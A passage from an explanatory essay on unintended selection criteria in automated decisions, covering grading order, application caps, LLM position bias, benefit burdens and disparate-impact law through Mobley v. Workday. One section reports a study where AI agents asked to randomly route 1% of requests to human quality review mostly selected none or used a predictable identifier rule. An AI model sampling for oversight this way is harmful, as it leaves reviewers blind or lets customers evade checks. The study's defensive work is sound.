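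The scores require evidence, though, and people who struggle with forms and deadlines may have trouble supplying it. Checking the evidence takes staff time, and applicants have a reason to exaggerate. A ranking can also separate two people by a meaningless fraction of a point. A programme can avoid that by sorting applicants into a few broad bands of need, serving the neediest band first, and drawing lots within the band where the places run out.

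## Order of review: when position in the list decides

Reviewers usually work down a list of applications, which software orders by a *sort key* such as surname, date of arrival or case number. Whoever chose the key probably wanted cases to be easy to find, but the key becomes a selection criterion in effect if a case's position changes its outcome. This can happen because reviewers judge later cases differently, perhaps from fatigue, or stop before the end of the list.

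A tired reviewer may give a low score to a case late in the list, and that score looks like any other low score in the records. If a reviewer stops early, the remaining cases get no score. An employer can count those cases only if its software records which files reviewers opened.

### Grades by surname

Canvas is the most widely used software for running university courses in the United States and Canada. Its grading tool, SpeedGrader, lists students' work alphabetically by surname unless the grader changes the setting. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) studied how this order affects grades at the University of Michigan. It started with 30 million grades given by people between 2014 and 2022, and kept about 10 million after excluding pass/fail assignments, very fast grading and a few other categories.

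Work graded late in the queue got lower grades. The last ten of 60 pieces scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten, after adjusting for students' past grades and other characteristics. The decline also appeared when graders moved around the list in no particular order, so differences between students with surnames early and late in the alphabet can't explain it.

Alphabetical order makes the same students bear this decline every time. When graders followed it, students with A surnames were graded eighth on average, and those with Z surnames fortieth. The university's account, UMSI's *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), reports that students with surnames from A to E scored 0.3 points out of 100 higher than they did when graded in random order, while those at the end of the alphabet scored 0.3 points lower. The Hechinger Report specifies that the 0.6-point gap is between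 surnames from A to E and those from U to Z.

About 5% of graders worked from Z to A, and the gap reversed for them. This is the strongest evidence that grading order caused the gap, because a real difference in ability would have favoured the same students in either order.

The text of the paper gives a much larger surname effect, about 0.15 standard deviations at each end of the alphabet. The paper's chart shows roughly a tenth of that, which is more consistent with 0.3 points. The surname gap is smaller than the gap between early and late work because the average assignment had fewer than 30 submissions, so few students were fiftieth in the review order.

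A gap of 0.6 points matters mainly near a cut-off. Assume that grades follow a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and that a scholarship requires 90. Then 16.6% of students with a 0.3-point advantage qualify, compared with 15.2% of those with a 0.3-point disadvantage. The impact ratio is 0.91, well above the four-fifths threshold, but students at the end of the alphabet did nothing to deserve the lower rate.

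Alphabetical order put students with surnames from U to Z at a disadvantage, even though their average scores were slightly higher than any other group's. Comparing average grades by surname would therefore not have revealed the problem. These students were also more likely than those from A to E to be Asian (31% compared with 14%) or international (25% compared with 8%). Alphabetical order therefore affects ethnic groups differently, even though it isn't based on ethnicity.

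Pei and colleagues found that late work attracted more regrade requests, even after they adjusted for the score. They take this as evidence against the possibility that graders got better at spotting mistakes as they went along, which would make the early grades the inaccurate ones. But they defined a piece's position by the last time its grade changed, so a successful regrade request could move a piece to the end of the queue. Comparing students by surname avoids this problem. When graders followed alphabetical order, students late in the alphabet did request more regrades, but the difference was tiny.

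The obvious remedy is to shuffle the list. According to UBC Arts ISIT's *New Canvas SpeedGrader and Gradebook updates* (2024), the June 2024 release of Canvas let instructors view students in random order but kept alphabetical order as the default. Few instructors may use the option. In Pei and colleagues' data, graders could already sort work by submission time through a settings menu but did so for less than 0.5% of submissions. The Michigan researchers suggest making random order the default.

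Shuffling doesn't stop graders from becoming harsher, but it spreads the effect over different students. If a student's place in a random queue shifts each grade by a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of ten assignments shifts by a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. This averaging doesn't help with a single final exam. Graders can also correct some of the drift by hiding all grades until they finish and then going back over the early ones. *Randomizing SpeedGrader ABC's*, a post on the Canvas community forum, describes this practice as common.

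### The top of an email list

List position can matter much more when readers stop early than when graders get tired. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, emails economists a weekly list of new working papers. Until 2015 the order depended on when each paper was ready, which was effectively random. *It's Good to Be First*, by Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, found that the paper at the top was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. They think readers short of time skim the first few titles. The effect on citations is the most striking, because citing a paper usually takes more thought than clicking on it.

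The NBER changed the list because of this finding. Its president, Jim Poterba, announced that each of the more than 23,000 weekly messages would have its own random order, so that every paper would come first for roughly the same number of readers (Quartz, *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias*). A single random order sent to everyone would still have given one paper the whole advantage each week.

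Separate orders help a hiring committee too. If three reviewers each have time for 20 of 100 applications and all start at the top of the same list, they read the same 20 and nobody reads the other 80. If each reviewer gets a separate random order, every application has a 49% chance of getting at least one reader (1 − 0.8³). The reviewers have no more time than before, though, so most of the applications they read get only one reader, and the committee has fewer second opinions.

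An organisation can instead make use of the readers' habit. In a summary for VoxEU, Feenberg and colleagues suggest that designers could account for this bias in the algorithm that orders a list. If a recruiter will read only 50 of 500 applications, they should be the 50 most promising, provided the employer has a reasonable way to identify them. Position then reflects the stated criterion. But if the ranking is poor, the recruiter may never see the promising applications it placed too low, and so may not discover its mistakes.

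### Job postings that close after a set number of applications

A recruiter who reads only the first few pages of results selects by whatever the software sorts on. If the oldest applications come first, people who applied late lose out, and if the newest come first, early applicants do. An employer can also cap the number of applications in advance.

US federal agencies openly close some job postings after a set number of applications. OPM's *When does a job announcement close* lists this "applicant cut-off" as one of three ways a posting can close. The posting comes down at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the day the agency receives the set number, so applicants aren't racing by the second as Canada's sponsors were. OPM's *Setting a number of applications per announcement* shows that a personnel officer only has to tick a box and enter a number up to 99,999 to set the limit.

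A cap on applications limits the work of reviewing them. An agency might accept only 100 applicants for an entry-level clerical job open to all citizens because such a job attracts many, according to a federal recruiter's explanation published by HERC (2019), a jobs network for universities. Specialist jobs can fill up quickly too. The State Department wanted at least 50 data scientists in April 2022 and reached its cap of 250 applicants on the first day, according to Nextgov's *State Department taps assessment-based hiring process for data scientists* (2022). It raised the cap to 400 and reopened the posting, which filled again within a day. FedScoop's *USDS pilot to hire data scientists at 10 agencies* reports that ten agencies with 63 openings between them received 500 applications in less than 48 hours.

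The effect of a cap on applications depends on whether the agency then ranks the applicants. In one posting on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, the Education Department's student aid office limits a data management job to the first 200 applications and then ranks the qualified applicants. In another posting, the agency accepts the first 250 applications and sends everyone among them who meets the requirements to the hiring official, without ranking them. Early applicants therefore need only meet the minimum standard to reach that official, while the cap excludes better candidates who apply later.

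The agency may lose little by capping applications. Suppose 1,000 people want to apply, the agency considers only the first 200, and when people apply is unrelated to their ability. The best of the first 200 will be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 3.2 for the best of all 1,000. Since agencies can't measure ability perfectly, the real loss would be smaller still. The other 800 people lose any chance of getting the job, so they have much more reason than the agency to object to the cap.

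There is little public evidence on who applies early. People with job alerts, a finished federal résumé or a friend at the agency probably have an advantage. Veterans may be at a disadvantage in the student aid posting. Those with preference rank ahead of other qualified applicants, but they have to attach discharge papers, and the agency accepts no documents after the posting closes. A veteran who waits for a copy of the papers may apply after the cap is reached, or may lose the preference by applying without them. An agency can't study the people who came too late, because it has no applications from them, and they may not count as applicants in a legal test for bias.

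USAJOBS requires agencies to state any application limit in the posting. *Recruiting and Hiring Agency Attorneys* (2019), from ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, recommends that agencies do the same when they hire lawyers. Disclosure tells people who see the posting on the first day to hurry, but it doesn't help those who see it on the third. If hiring law allows it, an agency that can review only 200 applications could keep the posting open for two weeks and then draw 200 at random, in a lottery like Canada's, though more people would then spend time on applications that nobody reads.

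### AI models that compare CVs or choose tools

The order of CVs in a list of ten can affect which one a language model chooses, even though the model doesn't get tired or run out of time halfway down. The usual test is to swap the order and ask again. *With a Grain of SALT* (2024) explains that a model comparing two CVs may favour the first because it comes first, and checks how consistently its AI judge chooses when positions change.

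A model might pick the better CV in 70 of 100 pairs regardless of order, but pick whichever comes first in the other 30. If the employer lists CVs by date of arrival, the earlier applicant wins all 30. The employer can find those pairs by running every pair in both orders and seeing where the model's choice changes, then send them to a person. Tossing a coin would remove the advantage of applying early, but it wouldn't make the choices any more accurate.

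Researchers often use *counterbalancing* to avoid running each pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues varied the order across their pairs of CV summaries so that any preference for the first or second position would cancel out on average. This works for measuring a model's average bias, but it doesn't protect an individual applicant, whose CV still appears in only one position.

Position bias can also be mistaken for another kind of bias. If a researcher always lists the woman's CV first, a model that favours the first CV will seem to favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test by Rozado that examined gender and position together across 22 models and 70 professions. Nearly all the models preferred women. A model may also favour a label such as "candidate A". *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) separates the effects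 of label and position by moving labels and CVs through the positions independently and averaging the results.

AI agents face similar choices when they need a tool, such as a weather service, and several companies offer one that would do the job. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models 1,000 requests, each with five interchangeable tools. They ran every request five times and rotated the list so that each tool came first once. Their measure of position bias is

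δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|

where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to position i. It equals the share of choices that would have to move to make all five positions equally popular. A model that chooses evenly scores 0, and one that always takes the first tool scores 0.8.

| Model | Position bias | Bias towards particular tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | 0.33 |
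| ToolLLaMA | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.17 | 0.33 |

If all of DeepSeek's excess had gone to the first position, it would have chosen the first tool about 70% of the time instead of 20%. Blankenstein and colleagues found that position mattered most when the model had no strong favourite among the tools. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that always picks the same tool will pick it once in each position as the list rotates, so its position bias is zero.

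These models are old, and larger models were generally less biased than smaller ones, so the newest may do better. But a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in Microsoft's simulated marketplace, but it showed a clear position bias here.

Shuffling the tools for each request spreads the advantage of position among them, but it doesn't remove the preference for particular tools. In Blankenstein and colleagues' stronger remedy, a model first picks out all the tools that could do the job, and one of them is then chosen at random. This makes sense when the tools are interchangeable, but it would be a bad way to hire, because the best candidate would have the same chance as someone who barely qualified.

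Testing every order of a longer list is impractical, since ten CVs can appear in 3.6 million orders. Rotating the list takes only ten runs, and in the tool experiment rotation gave results very similar to those from random orders. A model may choose the same CV in every rotation and still be wrong, for example because it favors CVs in its own writing style. An employer can also avoid the list by having the model score each CV separately, as Chen and Xiao did in their test of CV layouts.

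### Asking an AI agent to pick at random

Several of these remedies need a random choice, and an organisation might ask an AI agent to make it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested whether agents can. They told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to a person for quality checks, choosing "at random, independently of their content". Each request had a randomly generated 32-character identifier.

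OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol selected 9 of 1,008 requests, or 0.89%, which seemed good at first, but it mostly picked requests whose identifiers, read as numbers, were in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Those are roughly the identifiers that begin with 00 or 01, and about half of those that begin with 02. When Ezaki and colleagues tried a new batch of 1,008 requests, Sol selected 17 of the 18 with identifiers in the lowest 1% and none of the other 990.

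The other models rarely selected anything. In the first batch, GPT-6 Luna chose four requests, Claude Sonnet 5 chose two and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose none. When requests had no identifier, the four models selected none in 384 attempts. Possibly, an agent that judges one request at a time always answers "no" because that is the right answer 99% of the time.

Sol's method isn't necessarily unfair. If the identifiers are random, the requests it picks will be typical of the rest, and some monitoring software deliberately selects by identifier so that different machines pick the same records. One problem is that the choice is predictable, so a customer who knew the rule and could influence the identifier could avoid review. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test whether anyone would manage this.

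A bigger practical problem is that many identifiers aren't random. A common type begins with the time of creation, so identifiers from the same day start with nearly the same digits. Those created in 2026 fall about 0.6% of the way up the range. Ezaki and colleagues gave Sol 48 requests with identifiers of this type, and it selected 37 when asked for 1% but none when asked for 0.5%. A company that switched to this type could overwhelm its reviewers or end up with no reviews at all, depending on the percentage it asked for. Adding hyphens to the same identifiers made Sol select none at either rate.

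Several agents may not provide an independent check. In a separate experiment with groups of four Sol agents, each agent decided whether to take part in a task, with a target of one in three taking part. When all four saw the same identifier, they made the same decision in 91% of groups, compared with the 19% expected from independent decisions. Telling the agents to choose independently reduced the agreement but didn't remove it.

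Forbidding the agents to use the identifier or any other part of the request didn't help either, because all four models then stopped selecting requests. Giving them a random number with each request did work. In a batch of 1,008 requests, the models followed the number between 1,004 and 1,008 times. They also selected all six requests that they should have selected based on the numbers, but six is too few to show that an agent would reliably catch rare cases.

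The numbers have to come from a source that the people sending the requests can't predict or influence. Ezaki and colleagues point out that ordinary software could make the whole selection instead. It could draw 1% of the requests and send them straight to a person, without the agent deciding which to check.

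## Who is responsible for a criterion nobody chose

When people say that nobody chose a criterion, they usually mean that nobody chose the rule's effect, and often that nobody knew about it. For example, somebody decided that Canvas would list students by surname, and instructors leave that setting alone every term, but nobody at the university decided to give lower marks to students with surnames late in the alphabet. Whether people are excused for an effect they didn't choose depends on what they could have found out about it and what they did once they knew.

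### Purpose and effect

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, held that the purpose of a system is what it does, and saw no point in crediting it with a purpose it constantly fails to achieve. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he describes a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that other parts of his car broke while he waited. The company may have wanted to avoid tying up money in stock, but Beer called it a system for not supplying spare parts. He knew the example was a little absurd, and took it to show that observers attribute purposes to systems. On his view, an employer with a 48-hour booking window is testing how fast applicants reply, regardless of the criteria in its job advertisement.

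Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected in 2025 that this turns every failure and side effect into a purpose. A hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients would have the purpose of curing only two-thirds, and one purpose of New York's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, his reply to defenders of Beer's slogan, he argues that knowing what people are trying to do helps predict what they will do next. Iran's intelligence service keeps failing to stop Israeli infiltration, but anyone who knows it is trying will correctly expect it to interview security staff and intercept messages.

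The same test works on an operational rule. Suppose the employer in the scheduling example is told that its window drops 252 of 1,000 qualified applicants. If it wants skill, it will lengthen the window or explain why it can't. If it does neither, it probably cares more about speed or convenience than it admitted. Until the employer knows the figure, its behavior is only weak evidence of what it wants.

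One of Alexander's readers takes a middle view, that anyone who knows a system's outcomes and keeps it going has tacitly accepted them as its real purpose. Calling them the purpose goes too far, since New York's transport officials know about the exhaust fumes and still don't want them. But people can be responsible for an effect they merely accept. The officials have to justify the fumes against the price of cleaner buses, and the employer has to justify losing 252 people against the drawbacks of waiting three more days, which would keep all but 44 of them.

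American constitutional law distinguishes foreseeing an effect from intending it. Massachusetts used to give veterans absolute preference for many state jobs, when more than 98% of its veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that legislators could foresee the effect on women, but found no intentional discrimination. It required proof that they had chosen the rule at least partly because of that effect, not merely in spite of it. Very few rules in automated pipelines would meet that test, so people who challenge them mostly rely on laws that don't require proof of intent.

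### Burdens that somebody wanted

Sometimes somebody did choose the effect. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan argue in *Administrative Burden* (2018) that politicians often use paperwork to limit programmes they would find hard to cut openly. People have to learn that the programme exists, comply with its demands and put up with the stress and stigma of claiming. In the book's account of Medicaid in Wisconsin, these burdens fell under governors who wanted to extend coverage and rose under one who didn't.

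Officials rarely admit to such a strategy, though they sometimes accuse their predecessors of it. Ron DeSantis, Florida's governor, said in 2020 that the state's unemployment website seemed to have "pointless roadblocks" meant to make people give up. He had inherited the site and had an incentive to blame someone else for it, so his remark is weak evidence of what its designers wanted.

Foresight is easier to prove than intent. Before Congress passed the Medicaid work requirement in 2025, the Congressional Budget Office forecast that it would leave roughly five million more people uninsured, so nobody who voted for it can call a large loss of coverage a surprise. The forecast doesn't show that supporters wanted eligible people to lose coverage, because they could have hoped that the losses would fall on people who refused to work.

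Officials usually reply that paperwork keeps payments accurate and protects public money. The fall in Indiana's overpayment rate suggests they have a point, but the argument is stronger for some requirements than for others. An office can use a payslip to help judge eligibility, but it can infer very little from a missed deadline, as Michigan discovered.

Incentives can also keep a burden in place when nobody wants to drive people away. The federal government can penalise states for paying SNAP recipients the wrong amount, but it imposes no comparable penalty for wrongly refusing people. A manager who only wants to avoid a penalty will therefore tend to prefer strict rules. A harsh rule isn't enough to show that someone chose the burden it creates, though Herd and Moynihan are right that burdens are often political choices.

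### One rule at many employers

A rejected applicant may care less about anyone's intentions than about the rule being arbitrary. Replying within 48 hours, for example, has little to do with cooking. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that a single arbitrary decision generally doesn't wrong the person it excludes.

Creel and Hellman first argue that "arbitrary" here most plausibly means that, on good evidence, the rule doesn't serve the employer's own goals. It can't mean that the decision follows no rule, because an algorithm is a set of rules. But an applicant who complains of arbitrariness in this sense is claiming that the employer owes it to her to pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no such general duty. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but wrongs nobody. Rejecting people for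 their race does wrong them, because race is a bad reason, and it would be just as wrong if it were profitable.

Creel and Hellman consider an exception for someone who spent time applying because she trusted the advertised criteria. She might be entitled to have the employer use them, though they doubt that this is usually enough to bind the employer. An applicant could make this complaint about a job advertisement that lists skills but leaves out the 48-hour limit. Mentioning the limit would answer most of the complaint, but wouldn't help people who can't meet the limit.

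Their conclusion changes when many employers make the same mistake about the same people. Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them.

| | Wrong rejections in total | People whom all five reject |
|---|---|---|
| Employers make independent mistakes | 10,000 | About 3 |
| Employers use identical software | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The total is the same, but with identical software it all falls on 2,000 people who have no other employer to try. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, since it does not even predict good work. Ordinary fairness measures can miss the problem because the 2,000 people could be spread evenly across races and sexes.

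Shared software defaults create this kind of exclusion only if they affect the same people each time. The cook whose CV lost its dates will have the same problem at every employer that uses the same parser, because her layout doesn't change between applications. Reply speed varies more. In the scheduling example, a member of the slow group misses 37% of the 48-hour windows but has only a 0.7% chance of missing five in a row, if each reply time is independent of the last. A night worker or someone who shares a phone has the same difficulty every week, so their true chance is higher.

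Employers also change many of the settings they receive. AvatarFleet's customers choose their own number of idle days, so an applicant who fails at one company might pass at another. But these companies all inherit the same definition of inactivity, so an applicant who sees no reason to log in again is at risk at all of them. The shared definition fits Creel and Hellman's argument better than the time limit does.

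Their remedy is to reduce the uniformity, for example by adding randomness so that different employers reject different people. This makes sense for a ranking that is bound to contain mistakes, but less sense for a deadline. Most applicants would be better off if every employer allowed 120 hours than if each picked a window at random between 24 and 120 hours.

The argument that one arbitrary rule wrongs nobody applies to fields such as hiring and lending, where the decision-maker is mostly free to choose its own criteria. A benefits agency, by contrast, has a duty to apply conditions set by law. It is also usually the only place to claim, so one bad rule at a state's Medicaid office can shut a person out of the whole programme even if no other institution copies it.

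### The speed of a judgment

A process often needs a deadline, but that doesn't explain why the person who set it chose ten days over thirty. Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, argues that the speed of an automated decision affects its accuracy and fairness, and that designers should treat speed as a choice.

A fast decision can come before the evidence. Susser imagines a social media post in which someone threatens to kill the recipient. Later posts might show that the two are friends and that the recipient had lured the sender to a surprise party. Software that classified the first post immediately would get it wrong, however accurately it interpreted the words. A benefits system that decides on the tenth day has the same problem if the payslip arrives on the twelfth.

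Susser points out that speed can shift burdens from one part of a process to another, which he calls *displacement*, though he doesn't claim that speed is always bad. Michigan saved staff time by treating a failure to reply as fraud, but later had to review the cases and settle a lawsuit. Speed also helps some people while harming others. With a 48-hour window, applicants who reply quickly may get their interviews sooner, while those who reply slowly bear the whole burden. An employer that counts only the days saved will overlook the slower applicants.

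### Rules that a court can't see

US agencies normally have to publish a binding rule and invite comments before adopting it. They can often change a software setting without doing either. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that some settings bind officials just as firmly, and that judges may never learn of them.

His main example is the software that disability examiners at the Social Security Administration must use. It takes them through a series of screens and produces the official explanation that judges later review. In one update, the agency, without amending the regulation, stopped examiners from using one vocational rule to decide a case. A judge reading the explanation cannot tell whether the examiner considered a line of reasoning and rejected it or never had the option. The agency said it was preventing inadvertent use of the rule, so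 this update may simply have stopped mistakes.

In a clearer case, Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the recommendations that its risk assessment software could make about people in detention. Talbert cites an estimate that this halved the number of releases.

He would consider public rulemaking only where officials have to use the software, the software limits lawful ways of reasoning, and its output becomes part of the court record. A shorter response window might fail that test, because it changes how many people lose a benefit without limiting how an examiner can reason. But the record can be just as misleading, because a judge who reads "no response" learns something about the claimant but not who set the deadline or whether the letter arrived.

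### Each step of the process: *Connecticut v. Teal*

The main American law on unintended discrimination is *disparate impact*. The doctrine grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required a high school diploma and test scores for its better jobs without showing that either measured the ability to do them. The Supreme Court ruled that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" (quoted in Scott, 2026). Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

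Neither side in a disparate-impact lawsuit has to prove what anyone intended. The person suing identifies a practice and shows that it has an unequal effect by race, sex or another protected characteristic. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, the person suing can still win by proposing a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

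*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) applied the doctrine to a single step in a selection process. A state agency considered candidates for promotion to supervisor only if they passed a written test. Black candidates did worse on the test, but the agency then promoted a larger share of them than of white candidates.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
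| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |

The court rejected, by five votes to four, the agency's argument that only the final result mattered. The impact ratio on the test was 0.68, and the Black candidates who failed it had lost their chance of promotion, however other Black candidates fared afterwards. The dissenters replied that a disparate impact claim concerns the treatment of a group, and that this group had done well overall. They also feared that employers would give up testing.

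The majority's approach suits automated pipelines better, because a later stage can't help someone whom an earlier one removed. It would also catch the pattern in Bower and colleagues' toy example, where two unequal stages cancelled each other out. An employer whose deadline excludes too many women can't make up for it by favouring other women at the interview.

Under an exception in the 1991 law, a court may treat a whole selection process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. An employer's records can therefore affect what applicants have to prove. Applicants can challenge the deadline alone if the software logs which applicants each step removed, but they may have to challenge the whole process if it keeps only the final list.

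### Paydays and cancelled shifts

English judges dealt with an unintended effect in a different way in *Johnson* (2020). Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people, depends on the wages a person receives in each monthly assessment period. Four working single mothers had paydays close to the end of their periods. When payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, their employers paid them early or late, so they sometimes received two salaries in one period and none in the next.

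Some parents lost money when two monthly salaries landed in the same benefit period, because they could earn only a fixed amount each month before their benefit fell. Suppose the first £200 is exempt and the benefit then falls by 63p for each further pound. A mother who earns £1,000 a month loses £504 of benefit in each period, or £1,008 over two. If both salaries land in the first period, she loses £1,134 in that period and nothing in the second. She is £126 worse off although her wages haven't changed.

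The Court of Appeal ruled that the minister had acted irrationally by refusing to fix a known problem. It didn't need to find that anyone had planned the problem. The government had argued that exceptions would be costly and hard to fit into an automated system. The court gave more weight to the fact that the problem was predictable, affected tens of thousands of people and had a narrow solution. In November 2020 the government changed the regulations so that officials could move a salary into a different period.

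A year later, the same court upheld a similar rule in *Pantellerisco* (2021). A mother paid every four weeks worked enough hours to escape the cap on her benefits, but 11 of her 12 monthly assessment periods contained only one payment, so the calculation treated her as earning too little. The judges decided that the government could reasonably keep a simple monthly calculation. The government's knowledge of the effect wasn't enough to make the rule unlawful, and ministers had much more freedom to defend a basic feature of the system than a narrow anomaly.

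Deliveroo's food delivery riders in Italy booked shifts through a system that gave earlier access to riders with better scores. Cancelling a shift with less than 24 hours' notice lowered a rider's reliability score, even if the rider was ill, caring for a child or on strike. Trade unions sued. A court in Bologna considered whether Deliveroo could defend the system by saying that it treated everyone alike, and in December 2020 found that the system discriminated indirectly.

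Deliveroo excused riders for some reasons, including certain accidents at work and faults in its own platform. The court inferred that the company could take reasons into account when it wanted to, and so had chosen to ignore the others. Deliveroo, which had already stopped using the system, complained that the case hadn't produced a real example of discrimination and that the ruling rested on potential harm. That objection has some force if the aim is to compensate victims, but stopping a rule before it harms more people is a good reason to act on how the rule works.

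### State rules on schedules and reaction times

California has written some of these ideas into employment regulations that explain how existing discrimination law applies to automated decisions. The regulations took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The council's 2024 draft, *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems*, already defined adverse impact to include facially neutral practices.

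The regulations specifically cover software that screens or ranks applicants by their schedules, because it may disadvantage people with religious obligations, disabilities or medical conditions. If it does, the employer has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary, and give applicants a way to request an accommodation. Under the regulations, tests of reaction time may also discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and an employer may have to accommodate those applicants.

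They don't single out response windows, but an applicant could make a similar argument. A 48-hour window that opens on Friday afternoon leaves an observant Jewish applicant about half as long to reply as someone who can answer on the Sabbath. To prove that this happens regularly, applicants would need to know when invitations went out and when replies came in. Akin's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) explains that employers must now keep their automated-decision data for at least four years. A court therefore has some chance of seeing those times.

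Connecticut's governor signed a new AI law on 27 May 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer. Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* reports that, since 1 October, employers there can no longer defend themselves against a discrimination complaint by saying they used an automated tool, though a court may consider their efforts to test for bias.

### The federal retreat

The federal government is moving the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the Justice Department objected on constitutional grounds to the EEOC's reading of Title VII.

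Neither step changes the statute. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce Title VII's disparate-impact provisions. It adds that withdrawing the federal selection guidelines would remove a safe harbour for employers who had validated their tests. An employer could therefore face fewer federal investigations but have less protection when an applicant sues.

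People who rely on public benefits have fewer alternatives. Title VI, a separate law, bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including those run by state benefits agencies. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, which left enforcement largely to the federal government. The Justice Department has removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations without taking public comments, and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program expects other agencies to follow. A claimant could still sue, as people in Michigan did, but would have to find a constitutional violation or another law that fits.

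### *Mobley v. Workday*

When an employer uses another company's software, each can blame the other for what the software does. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

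Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, but in 2024 she allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. If employers had handed Workday the work of screening applicants, as Mobley alleged, Workday could be liable as their agent. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* lists race, disability and age claims as going forward, each under a different federal law.

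The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants over 40 join it. She reasoned that they could all use the same evidence on whether the software disadvantaged older people, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations, as Bloomberg Government reports. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view, according to HR Dive, but Lin did not. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records. Employers also have an easier defence under the age law, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and a prompt reply might well count as one.

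Claims under California law have survived too. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that Lin allowed applicants outside California to rely on the state's law because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Workday took part in the misconduct from its California headquarters. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, according to The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*.

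The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent much larger groups of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that the case concerns three different features, which each customer switches on and configures for itself. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored or screened most of those 15,000 people. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

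The dispute is partly about the uniformity that worries Creel and Hellman. If Workday's more than 11,500 customers all use the features in much the same way, the same fault could count against an applicant at many employers, and a class action would be a sensible way to deal with it. If they use the features very differently, an applicant rejected by one employer has a better chance at the next, but anyone wrongly rejected may have to sue employers one at a time.

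Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applicants would report rejection or silence from both sets of employers even if the features were biased. According to testimony cited by the plaintiffs, employers made about 27 million offers through Workday in 2024 in response to 356 million applications, or about one for every 13.

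A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants passed at the two sets of employers. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages and that their expert didn't analyse age. It has also said that its tools aren't trained to identify age, race or disability. Leaving out such information can prevent deliberate discrimination, but it also makes accidental discrimination harder to find, and a company's lack of age records isn't evidence that older applicants did just as well.

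Workday may be right that it rejects nobody, and an employer may be right that it never knew how the software treated older people. If both excuses succeed, nobody is responsible. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The vendor should normally bear the cost of a parser that loses dates or a poor definition of inactivity, because it can correct the fault once for all its customers. The employer should bear the cost of a 48-hour limit that it set itself.

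## How to audit a pipeline for unintended criteria

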